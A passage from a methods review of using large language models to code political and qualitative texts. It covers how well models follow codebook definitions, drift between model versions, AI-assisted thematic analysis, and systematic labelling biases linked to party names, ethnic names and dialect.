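Worked examples had a much stronger effect than definitions. For each text, the researchers found the most similar human-coded texts and put them in the prompt. When these examples carried the old labels and the definitions used new ones, Mistral-7B's F1 under the new scheme was about 0.02. Relabelling the same examples to match the new definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. The model therefore adopted a new meaning for a familiar name when examples demonstrated it, though it may have been copying labels from similar texts without using the definitions much. On two of the datasets, a rule that chose the most common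 label among the examples achieved 74% to 93% of the gain that the examples gave Mistral-7B.

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, ran a similar test that included GPT-4. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the right definitions and averaged 0.74 with the definitions swapped. The paper's worked example treats the original label as the right answer, so a model that fully followed the swapped definitions would have averaged zero or less. Mohammadi and colleagues interpret the drops in scores as a sign that models generally prioritize explicit definitions, but on this task GPT-4 seems mostly to have kept the usual meanings. On a less familiar task, sorting posts by the aspect of well-being they discuss, its score fell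 from 0.35 to 0.17, so the definitions had more influence there.

Unlike the three smaller models, GPT-4 also declined to answer when the researchers gave it flatly contradictory definitions for the sentence task. For a researcher, a refusal is much better than a silent failure because it draws attention to the codebook.

### Plausible but wrong definitions

Confusing two reasonable definitions of the same word is a more realistic mistake than defining "aid" as a threat, which no researcher would do deliberately. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a plain-language summary of a study at the California Institute of Technology, gives the example of "You are awful at this", which may count as toxic under an online game's rules but isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

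*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on five collections of online messages, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. Each model labelled 1,000 messages per collection. The study compared prompts that only named the task with prompts that added that collection's own definition, labelled examples, both, or another collection's definition.

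The researchers first asked each model to explain in its own words what made content toxic, then measured how close the explanation was to each collection's official definition. Models whose explanations were closer tended to label more accurately. Across 54 pairs of model and collection, including a sixth collection, the correlation was 0.41 after allowing for differences between collections. Measures of whether a model had memorised the messages showed no such relationship with accuracy. This suggests that models label most accurately when the researcher's definition matches their own, although a correlation cannot establish the cause.

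Adding instructions and examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when the prompt just named the task. For errors with a reported confidence above 90%, the correction rate was 20.8%.

Definitions also made some correct answers wrong. Adding the correct definition changed 11.3% of the labels but raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Since there were two possible labels, every change either corrected an answer or introduced an error. These averages imply that the definition corrected roughly 6.5 answers in every 100 and introduced nearly 5 errors.

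The borrowed definitions, however, clearly shifted the labels in the direction one would expect. Narrow definitions of hate speech made the models label too few messages, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad definitions of toxicity generally made them label too many, by up to 13 points. On comments from Fox News, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so it did not reveal when a definition was wrong for the task.

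These results look more favourable to the written definition than those of Mishra and colleagues. One explanation is that models will follow a definition that plausibly shifts the boundary of a familiar concept, but not one that contradicts the concept's name. If so, tests with swapped names overstate the risk that models will fail to follow most real codebooks, whose definitions stay fairly close to ordinary usage. The risk would remain for rules that depart from ordinary usage, such as excluding education from welfare. This explanation is a conjecture, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and the Caltech study concerned toxic messages rather than political texts.

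The models averaged 82.6% accuracy with one borrowed definition of hate speech, slightly better than with the right definitions. Casanova and colleagues suggest that the models' own concept of hate speech may have supported their performance, or that the human labels may fit the borrowed definition better than the official one. If the labels do fit it better, the human coders had also drifted from the official definition.

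### When the codebook is at fault

A model is unlikely to follow a rule that is missing from the codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li 2026) describes a codebook for statements about European Council summits. It distinguishes politicians who claim credit from those who share it or shift blame. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team apparently discussed some of the rules without adding them to the codebook.

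Tai and Li read five to ten texts for each common type of error. They attribute each disagreement to the model, the codebook, the reference label or a question the original definition left open. They revise the codebook only when the same fault in its wording recurs in most of the texts they read. For both codebooks they examined, the revisions reduced these errors on new texts.

Low agreement with human labels is weak evidence that a model has departed from the codebook's definitions, unless the codebook clearly settles the disputed cases. Tests that rearrange or rename parts of a codebook are less affected by vague definitions, because they compare the model's answers before and after the change, and any vagueness is present both times.

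### Newer models

No published study appears to have run these tests on the leading models of 2026. The models tested above date from early 2025 or before, and most were small even then. Current models follow long instructions much better, so they would probably do better on the elephant test and on reordered codebooks. It is harder to predict how they would handle a definition that conflicts with a familiar name, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama's greater ability mostly helped it recover the original label. A research team can easily check how a model handles its own codebook, since reordering the entries requires no human labels.

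### When the model changes

Labels can also shift because the model has changed. A researcher tests for construct drift by altering the codebook while keeping the model fixed, and for drift between versions by changing the model while keeping the texts and codebook fixed. Both kinds of drift can occur together, because a new version may have learned a slightly different meaning of "protest".

In political science, the main evidence comes from Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who in 2024 repeated the same labelling tasks over several months. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) reports that the labels varied substantially, as did the statistical estimates based on them. The models' labels varied more than crowd workers' did, except for those from a Llama model installed on the researchers' own computers. Timoneda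 and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison set several models against a single pool of workers, which would naturally vary less. They also warn that some commercial model names ending in "latest" refer to a new version whenever the company updates the model, without notice to the user.

More precise measurements come from judge models, which score the work of people or other models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, compared five pairs of model versions and found the newer version measurably stricter or more lenient in every pair. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), an update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the research proposals in the top 30%. The newer version gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, so it could barely rank them. Yang, Hou and Yang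 (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no robust gain between successive releases of the MiniMax M2 family.

None of these judges was coding political texts, and we can't tell from a change in severity whether the newer version is closer to the written definition. An update can also make little difference. When Benoit and colleagues used updated models to repeat their estimates of party positions from manifestos, the positions hardly changed on most issues.

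The usual advice for making labels reproducible is to download an open-weight model, keep that exact version and set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This works less well when researchers use the model through a routing service, which passes requests to different hosting companies. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie tested one such service, OpenRouter, on sentences from British manifestos and concluded that open weights and zero temperature were not enough to make the labels reproducible.

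## What categories do models choose when they get no codebook?

In the studies described so far, the researcher gave the model its categories. Applying a codebook written in advance is called deductive coding. Researchers who work with interviews often start without categories and build them from what people said in the transcripts, which is called inductive coding. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025), for example, an interviewee said of something on a smartphone that "it's usually always with me", and the coders labelled this remark "mobility".

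Thematic analysis, as developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, is among the most widely used methods for analyzing interviews. The researcher reads the transcripts several times, attaches short codes to passages that bear on the research question, and groups related codes into candidate themes. They then check whether each theme has a clear central idea and enough support, and define, name and write up the themes that remain.

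When a model codes texts without a codebook, it selects the relevant passages, labels them and groups them. It therefore supplies most of the framework, although the prompt provides the research question and often a preferred style of code.

### One remark under two theories

Categories depend on what the reader is looking for. *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with software engineers, one of whom said of a manager, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine." The researchers were studying observational learning, or how people learn by watching what others do and what comes of it. They gave GPT-4 this context, and it coded the remark as "recognition of false empathy" and "observation of inauthentic managerial behavior". It then placed the remark in a theme called "Learning by Contrast with Negative Models", along with codes about toxic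 leadership and missing soft skills.

The same remark could be coded differently in a study of emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing the feelings one shows as part of a job. It could become an example of "surface acting", in which a worker displays a feeling without having it. The remark would then be about the manager's work, and the engineer would be the audience. The category would also include a remark from an engineer who hides irritation from a client, but probably not general complaints about toxic leadership.

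Both readings are reasonable, and both add to the remark, since the engineer did not mention learning anything or say that the company expected managers to look caring. Naming the theory in the prompt at least lets readers see which theory the model used. A model asked only to find themes still has to decide what the remark is about, but nobody has written down the assumptions behind its choice.

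### Models and people on the same interviews

In a study by Parfenova's team, three experts in qualitative research and six small open models coded the same 15 sentences. The experts then rated all the codes from 1 to 5, along with reference labels that earlier coders had agreed on through discussion. For the sentence "I can ask the voice assistant what the weather is like", the models' codes included "weather forecast" and "weather prediction", which are close to the reference label, "weather". The experts wrote "functional usage", "device feature" and "voice command".

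Parfenova and colleagues think the experts overcomplicated simple sentences like this one. But in a study of voice assistants, the experts' "functional usage" seems more helpful than the literal "weather", because it could also cover a remark about setting an alarm. On difficult sentences, the human codes generally received better ratings, though agreement was low throughout, with an alpha of 0.2. The models' literal codes may also partly reflect the set-up, since five of the six models were trained on examples of the reference labels and most prompts asked only for a sentence's main idea.

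Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, tested more capable models on 15 interviews about software engineers' well-being, which two researchers had already coded by hand. Four evaluators saw human and model codes for 24 passages side by side, without knowing which were which. Asked which codes better captured the meaning and addressed the research question, they chose the model's 58 times out of 95 (61%).

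That majority depends heavily on one evaluator, who preferred the model's codes 20 times out of 23. The other three preferred them 38 times out of 72 (53%), which is close to an even split. Martinez Montes and colleagues also suspect that concise, polished wording made the model's codes look better than they were. The model still did well, since the codes it was compared with came from experienced researchers.

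The evaluators then scored a new set of model codes from 1 to 4 on eight criteria. The average was highest (3.21) for explaining why a passage mattered and lowest (2.59) for balancing surface meaning with latent meaning, which is what a speaker implies without saying. They commented that most codes stayed too close to the surface. But the prompt had asked for "semantic" coding, which in Braun and Clarke's vocabulary means coding the surface meaning, so the model may have been following its instructions.

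*Evaluating Microsoft Copilot in Qualitative Health Research* found a similar weakness when Copilot analyzed six interviews. Its analyses kept the essential meaning of the manual analysis but were shorter and missed nuances and latent content.

*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) compared a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a researcher who had expertise in disability. Each produced five themes from interviews with 31 disabled students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant as sources of support at university. The researcher's themes included "power dynamics", which concerned control and empowerment. The model's included "Comparing Interaction Modes" and "Negotiating Risks, Limitations, and Social Concerns".

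Markelius and colleagues compared the two analyses by measuring how far they grouped the same remarks together, whatever the themes were called. The score was 0.231, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance. The model spread the remarks that the human analyst put under "power dynamics" fairly evenly across three themes. The study had no second human analyst, so we can't tell whether two people would have agreed much better.

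One student worried that robots might have unintended viewpoints "like sexism, racism, and ableism". The researcher coded this as "concern over ableism and other biases", and the model coded it as "concern about AI bias and discrimination". The model's code is accurate but more general, so a search of its codes for ableism would miss the remark.

In another case the model's code seems better. A student said they had taken time to formulate a question because the robot was so lifelike, but it didn't let them continue. The researcher coded this remark as "lifelike", and the model coded it as "robot interrupts before user finishes speaking". The paper's first author rated the model's code as poorly grounded in the remark, but it is closer to the student's complaint.

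### Textbook themes

Theme names show this generality most clearly. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, gave Copilot sets of health interviews that people had already analysed. One set came from parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and practitioners who support such parents. Copilot produced eight themes about the parents and none about the practitioners, and made up seven of its eight quotations, according to De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*.

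De Paoli blamed the procedure, in which Copilot received all the interviews and all the steps of thematic analysis at once. When De Paoli gave GPT-4o one interview and one step at a time, it produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners. Many of these matched the original themes, although De Paoli did the matching alone, mostly by comparing labels.

The themes match less closely than they appear to. The original analysis had the subthemes "coping strategy: façade" and "coping strategy: control", while GPT-4o had "Coping Mechanisms and Strategies". The human labels identify specific ways these parents cope, whereas GPT-4o's label names only the general topic. Some of the original themes, such as "managing emotions", are just as general, so the difference is one of degree.

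Models can also produce fewer themes than human analysts. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a human analyst made 19 themes and a model-based workflow made 10, a few of which held a large share of the codes. The workflow compared each new code with its existing themes, which may have made it less likely to create new ones.

Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency when they classified 231 studies by human researchers and 69 computational systems in *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation*. Most of the human studies inferred unstated meanings or reinterpreted the material through a theory, while the systems mostly described or grouped what people had said. This is evidence about what developers have built so far, and better models or prompts might well go beyond describing and grouping.

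### Eight models, different codebooks

Models also differ from one another. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had eight models from five companies build codebooks for six sets of workplace interviews. For each set, every model read the same 15 interviews and received the same instructions. GPT-4.1's codebooks had an average of 15 subcodes, while DeepSeek v4-pro's had 25.

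In one set, Claude Opus 4.8 divided workload into overall sustainability, working hours, the causes of workload, protected time and recovery, and stress or energy. GPT-4.1 divided it into intensity and sustainability, prioritising and allocating tasks, and fragmentation and task switching. A company using Claude's codebook could report how often its staff talked about their hours, and one using GPT-4.1's could report how often they complained of switching between tasks.

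The eight models then applied Opus's codebooks to all 668 interviews. Repeated runs of the same model agreed at an average alpha of 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model. Different models agreed at only 0.66 to 0.72, depending on the set of interviews. A researcher who runs one model several times may therefore mistake its stable labels for the only reasonable reading. Tamme and colleagues had each model write only one codebook per set, so some of the variety among the codebooks could be due to chance. They also had no human codebook for comparison and do not say which model's categories were best.

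### The interpretive objection

Some qualitative researchers would object to using models even if they did better on such tests. In *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (2025), an open letter by Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and others, 419 researchers from 32 countries argue that methods like reflexive thematic analysis require "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". A positioned researcher brings a particular history, training and relationship to the people in the study, and a reflexive one examines how these affect the reading. The analyst who saw power dynamics in the disabled students' interviews, for example, may have seen them because of years of work on disability.

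On this view, the analyst's subjectivity is a resource. Braun and Clarke, quoted by Glessmer (2026), argue that coding can never be accurate because it is always interpretation. If so, agreement between people is not the test of good coding, and a model's agreement with them doesn't show that it can do the analysis.

The letter also makes the stronger claim that generative AI is incapable of making meaning. The studies above can't settle this, but they are evidence against the idea that models only paraphrase, because evaluators judged that some model codes for the software engineers' interviews showed an understanding of metaphors and unstated concepts. The argument from position doesn't depend on the stronger claim, only on the fact that a researcher, unlike a model, can tell readers where an interpretation came from and take responsibility for it.

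Anyone who objects that no coding is accurate can't also reject a model's codes as inaccurate. Anyone who complains that "discrimination" loses what the student meant by "ableism" is assuming that some codes are more faithful to a speaker than others, and people can check how faithful a model's codes are.

### The reflexive reply

In *Scaling hermeneutics*, Dunivin (2025) accepts that coding is interpretation and has people define the categories. A research team reads a sample of texts, drafts a codebook, argues over difficult passages and revises the definitions. The team then rewrites the definitions for the model, tests the model's labels against human ones, and lets the model code the rest. Dunivin considers the rewriting interpretive work too, because researchers must state distinctions they had left implicit.

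The case study was about how the New York Times has portrayed the scholar and activist W. E. B. Du Bois since 1970. The team developed nine codes, including "collective synecdoche" for passages that mention Du Bois alongside others to represent a culture, era or ideology. GPT-4's agreement with the human labels averaged a Cohen's kappa (another statistic that corrects for chance) of 0.68 when it explained its decisions and 0.59 when it did not. These are good scores for such subtle categories, but they measure how well a model applies a human codebook, so they don't support letting a model write one.

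Dunivin also acknowledges that researchers who no longer code every text by hand know their material less intimately and lose some of the discussions in which coders resolve disagreements. In return, they can study collections too large for any team to read and find patterns that would not be visible in a small sample.

This compromise does not satisfy the letter's signatories, who call generative AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*. The two sides disagree about what coding is for. For the signatories, a researcher codes to understand the material and keeps developing that understanding until the last transcript. For Dunivin, coding also produces evidence about a large body of text, such as how often newspapers present Du Bois as an activist, and a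 model can help collect that evidence once the categories are stable. De Paoli goes further and asks only whether a person and a model together can produce results close enough to a human analyst's.

Dunivin's division of labour works best if the sample has revealed all the categories that matter. If a passage outside the sample needs a new category, a human coder might notice and revise the codebook, but a model told to choose among nine codes will probably use one of them or leave the passage uncoded.

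## Do a model's errors favour some parties and groups?

Most researchers who code texts then compare groups. They ask, for example, whether one party is more hostile to immigration than another, or whether refugees and their hosts hope for different things. For these comparisons, the number of errors a model makes matters less than whether its errors differ between groups.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which has no particular direction, from systematic error, which pushes labels consistently one way. Random error usually weakens a finding. Suppose 20% of one party's speeches and 40% of another's are hostile to immigration, and a coder mislabels a random 10% of each party's speeches. The coder will report about 26% and 42% as hostile, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.

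Differential error, whose rate or direction depends on who or what is being coded, can create a gap where none exists. In this invented example, two parties have each given 1,000 speeches, of which 300 are hostile:

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches that are hostile | 300 | 300 |
| Random error: hostile speeches missed | 30 | 30 |
| Random error: other speeches labelled hostile | 70 | 70 |
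| Random error: total labelled hostile | 340 | 340 |
| Differential error: hostile speeches missed | 80 | 20 |
| Differential error: other speeches labelled hostile | 20 | 80 |
| Differential error: total labelled hostile | 240 | 360 |

Both coders make 100 errors per party, so each is 90% accurate on each party's speeches. But the second coder finds hostility in 24% of Party A's speeches and 36% of Party B's. A larger sample would only make this false gap look more certain. A check on 100 hand-coded speeches would find about ten errors, too few to show reliably which party they favour.

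Higher accuracy limits this bias but does not remove it. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias a study's estimates. In the example above, errors on 5% of each party's speeches could still create a gap of up to 10 points.

A correct total does not guarantee an accurate comparison between groups either. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, a small model called Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, exactly the share in the reference labels. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, but these errors happened to cancel out in the total. They would not cancel out in a comparison between groups if most of the wrongly flagged tweets came from one group.

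### The same statement under different party names

The best way to find differential error is to change only who appears to be speaking. The political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer did this with human coders in 2018. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos, removed any party names, and randomly gave each one the name of one of four parties or no name. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for..." or "We Social Democrats stand for...". Ten coders then judged whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

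Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model judged all five versions of every statement ten times.

| Party named | Effect on human coders | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | More positive | "Positive" 13.9 points more likely |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | No clear effect | "Positive" 6.7 points more likely |
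| People's Party (centre-right) | No clear effect | Slightly more negative |
| Freedom Party (far right) | More negative | "Negative" 17.2 points more likely |

Only the names of parties at the extremes swayed the human coders, while the models also reacted to the names of the two centrist parties. The models' reactions were also stronger. In the 2024 preprint *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers compared the models with the human coders using a regression that accounts for differences between statements. They estimated that the Greens' name made a "positive" label about 46 percentage points more likely for the models and 22 points more likely for people.

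Part of that difference may be due to the models' consistency. GPT-4o changed 18% of the statements it had called neutral to positive, and none to negative, when the Social Democrats' name was added. People changed their labels in both directions at similar rates, as one would expect if they were often just undecided.

Telling the models to ignore the party did not stop their labels from varying with its name. But the effect seems to depend on the topic. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with 200 statements from Austrian debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive issues, they found no systematic difference between parties. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects may differ in current models.

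### When a name is legitimate context

Using the party's name is sometimes justified. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example of a politician saying "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." A Green probably means help, while a member of the Freedom Party probably means restrictions. A coder who ignored the speaker's party would lose information that any Austrian listener would have.

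Background knowledge can improve labels in other tasks as well. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) reports a test in which models judged whether statements by American politicians were true. GPT-4 and Gemini became slightly more accurate when told who made each statement, but adding the speaker's party changed accuracy unevenly. Knowing the speaker may also have helped the models recall a published fact-check, an advantage they wouldn't have with a new statement.

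Whether the party's name should affect the coding depends on whether a study measures what the party wants or what it says, as with the expert surveys of party positions. In a study of what parties say, the name should not change how a statement is coded. A study of whether the Freedom Party's language on immigration has become harsher would be partly circular if the coder inferred harshness from the party's name.

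Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, tested models on a task where a politician's name should clearly not affect the answer. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news, such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict," using only sentences that still made sense when the name changed. Seven models then classified each sentence, in six languages, as positive, negative or neutral about the politician.

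The judgements varied with the politician's name in every combination of model and language. The models labelled sentences about politicians of the left, centre-left and centre more favourably, and those about politicians of the right and far right less favourably. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their labels also differed more between political groups. Qwen-72B and Llama 3 70B, for example, labelled sentences about the far right less favourably than the smaller models in their families did. Overall accuracy was therefore a misleading guide to which model treated politicians most evenly.

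Replacing the real names with plausible fictional ones made the labels more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. But in Benoit and colleagues' study of manifestos, removing party names made almost no difference to GPT-4o's scores. The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of text. A summary of a party's policy usually makes its position clear, so the party's name has less influence than it does when the model labels a single ambiguous sentence.

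### Interviews with refugees and their hosts

Speakers can also differ in ways that no single word reveals. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews using 19 codes, including religious aspirations, high and low educational ambitions, and whether parents knew how to achieve what they wanted for the child.

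The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 2 detailed definitions and four worked examples for each code. They also trained a much simpler program, iQual, on the sociologists' labels. To look for differential error, they tested whether each coder's mistakes were related to the interviewee's characteristics, including refugee status, sex, education and income.

For iQual, one code out of 19 showed a relationship, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. For the language models, there was strong evidence of a relationship for many of the codes. The models also applied most codes too often. The sociologists coded secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo coded them about three times as often.

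These errors changed the conclusions. In the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions significantly more often than their hosts. With GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels, the estimated difference had the opposite sign and was no longer significant. The model's labels also suggested that parents had low educational ambitions more often when their eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' labels did not support.

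The comparison favours iQual in one respect. It learned from the same sociologists whose labels served as the standard, so if they had consistently misread refugees, iQual would have copied the mistake and been scored as correct. The models also worked from machine translations into English, which might be worse for one group than the other, though iQual had the same kind of problem.

The models are now badly out of date. Ashwin and colleagues (2025) also cover Llama 3 in the journal version and still conclude that the errors are not random. But even Llama 3 is old, so the result is more useful for deciding what to check than for predicting how a model from 2026 would code these interviews.

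### Errors that models share

In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) found the same kind of problem with different texts and somewhat newer models. They had four models code 2,459 replies to YouTube news videos, using up to five prompts per model. One question was whether viewers of satirical videos wrote more rational replies than viewers of other news. The human labels showed no significant relationship, but every combination of model and prompt produced a positive relationship, and most differed significantly from the human result.

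Most of the combinations were about 85% accurate, but independent mistakes could not explain how their errors were distributed across the replies. If 20 coders each made independent errors on 15% of the replies, all of them would match the human label on only about 4%. All 20 combinations matched it on about 20%, and on many other replies most or nearly half of the models departed from it together. In simulations, the best explanation was a shared tendency to depart from the human labels in the same way.

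Even if some of these differences were human mistakes, a majority vote among several models would do little to remove errors that the models share. Agreement between models is therefore not good evidence that a difference between groups is real.

Choosing the model with the best F1 did not help either. Across all the concepts they studied, Stolwijk and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's F1 and how far its result was from the human one. For rationality, combinations with higher F1 tended to be further from the human result. The only prompts whose results did not differ significantly from the human result were based on another study's instructions, and they did not stand out on the usual performance measures.

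### Sentiment and perceived ideology

Models can also exaggerate a relationship that does exist. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) estimated how much favourable or unfavourable language about a topic affected whether an article was labelled left, centre or right. The study used 9,830 articles labelled by experts at AllSides, an American organisation that rates political slant in the news.

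For most of the clearly partisan topics, people and models agreed on whether favourable language moved the label left or right. More favourable language about Donald Trump, for example, moved it to the right. But the size of the effect depended on the coder. On a scale where left is 0, centre is 1 and right is 2, a standard increase in favourable language moved the experts' label by 0.043 and that of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.106. A researcher using Llama's labels would have reported an effect about two and a half times as large.

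GPT-4o-mini also exaggerated the effects at first. After it was trained on the experts' labels, its estimate for Trump fell to 0.045, almost the same as theirs. The prompt asked for a label of left, centre or right without defining those terms, so the training may have taught the model what AllSides meant by them.

Llama's result needs some caution because Llama had also measured the articles' sentiment. If it misread an article as favourable to Trump, it might make the same mistake when judging the article's ideology, which would strengthen the apparent link. This can't explain why the untrained GPT-4o-mini exaggerated the effects too.

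The errors reported in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) suggest how this might happen. The study compared human and model judgements of bias in news about Israel and Palestine. Models, including GPT-5, relied heavily on sentiment toward the people and groups named in a text and had trouble separating quoted speech from the author's own view. A model that confuses the two will tend to label a neutral report by the views of the people it quotes. If some outlets quote politicians more than others do, the outlets will appear to differ in bias even when their own reporting is equally neutral.

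### Famous names, ethnic names and dialect

In a small test of prestige, Camuffo and colleagues asked a model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed, and told it that a named person backed one of them. The results with Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as the backer differed by 12 to 13 percentage points from those with an unknown name, and by less than a point from each other.

The researchers interpret this as a halo effect, in which fame affects a judgement that should not depend on it. But a rich investor's support may well make a business more likely to succeed, so the name could be legitimate context here too. The unknown name, Saeid Kazemi, belongs to one of the researchers and differs from the others in apparent ethnicity as well as fame. Because the test used only one pair of plans, it can show that names matter but not how much they matter in general.

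In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested ethnic names on a much larger scale. Nineteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered yes-or-no questions about people in 211 short biographies. The paired texts differed only in the name, which was associated with White Americans in one and with Black, Asian, Arab or Hispanic Americans in the other.

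The differences were mostly small but were in the same direction in nearly every model. Black names made "aggressive" about 1 percentage point more likely and "self-disciplined" 6 points less likely, each in 18 of the 19 models. Asian names made "intelligent" about 4 points more likely and "confident" about 4 points less likely. In a single model, a 1-point difference could easily be noise, and most of the individual tests were not significant. The agreement among models is more convincing, although models with similar training data do not provide independent evidence.

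Dialect had a much larger effect. Törnberg wrote 35 texts with the same content in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

| Judgement | Change when the text is in African American Vernacular English | Models showing this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
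| Hireable | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

Some of these gaps partly reflect how people use the rating terms. Many people take "professional tone" to mean formal standard English. The study had no human coders, so it doesn't show how large a gap they would have produced. The gaps in toxicity and intelligence are harder to defend because the paired texts say the same thing. A researcher who used these models to compare online communities could find more toxicity among speakers of the dialect even if what they said was no different.

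All 19 models judged people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3 points on average, but judged speakers of the dialect much less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected for the best-known form of discrimination, which is easy to test by changing a name. An audit that changed only names would have missed the larger bias against dialect speakers.

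### Does a model's political leaning predict its errors?

When models answer political questionnaires, their answers usually lean left. Their coding errors may favour the left as well, and some evidence supports this. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models gave more favourable labels to politicians on the left than to those on the right. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and GPT-4's classifications of news sources skewed slightly left compared with people's.

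The Austrian experiment is weaker evidence of favouritism than it may seem, because a model can label a Green statement as positive about immigration without approving of the statement. A model that favoured the Freedom Party but had learned the same facts about Austrian politics could well have responded to the party names in the same way.

A leaning could also cause different errors in different tasks. A left-leaning coder might describe left-wing politicians more favourably, but might regard left-wing views as ordinary and fail to label them left-wing. The two models that Ceron and colleagues used to classify documents identified 75% of the right-leaning news articles in a validation test but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. This is consistent with a left-leaning coder failing to label left-wing views as left-wing, though the left-leaning articles may have been harder to recognise.

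Other results, from translation and vote prediction rather than coding, suggest that models may handle mainstream politics better than the extremes on either side. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes earlier work in which models translated European Parliament speeches from the traditional left and right better than those from the radical left and far right. They also translated speeches from the Greens poorly. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models predicted the votes of centrist members most accurately and did better on the far right than on the far left.

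Reluctance to choose a side could produce a similar pattern. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, the three models that softened strong judgements were labelling tweets about abortion. Of these tweets, 67.5% opposed abortion, but Zephyr labelled only 27.9% as opposed and the other two models 43.9%. This could be a left-leaning error, since the tweets the models missed were mostly conservative, or a general tendency to soften strong views. Testing the models on tweets that mostly support abortion rights would help to distinguish the two.

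In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly by telling models to play different political roles. They gave eight open models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales from −10 to 10. Gemma 3 12B normally scored −2.73 on the economic scale, where negative scores are left-wing. It scored −7.42 when told to be a Marxist and 6.94 when told to support free markets.

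Changing the role affected the models' hate speech labels much less than their questionnaire answers, so a large change in answers need not bring a large change in labels. This doesn't rule out a connection between political leaning and labelling, because a role assigned in a prompt isn't the same as a leaning acquired in training. Differences between target groups were clearer. The models averaged 0.69 at distinguishing hateful from harmless posts about LGBTQ+ people and 0.57 for posts about women, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

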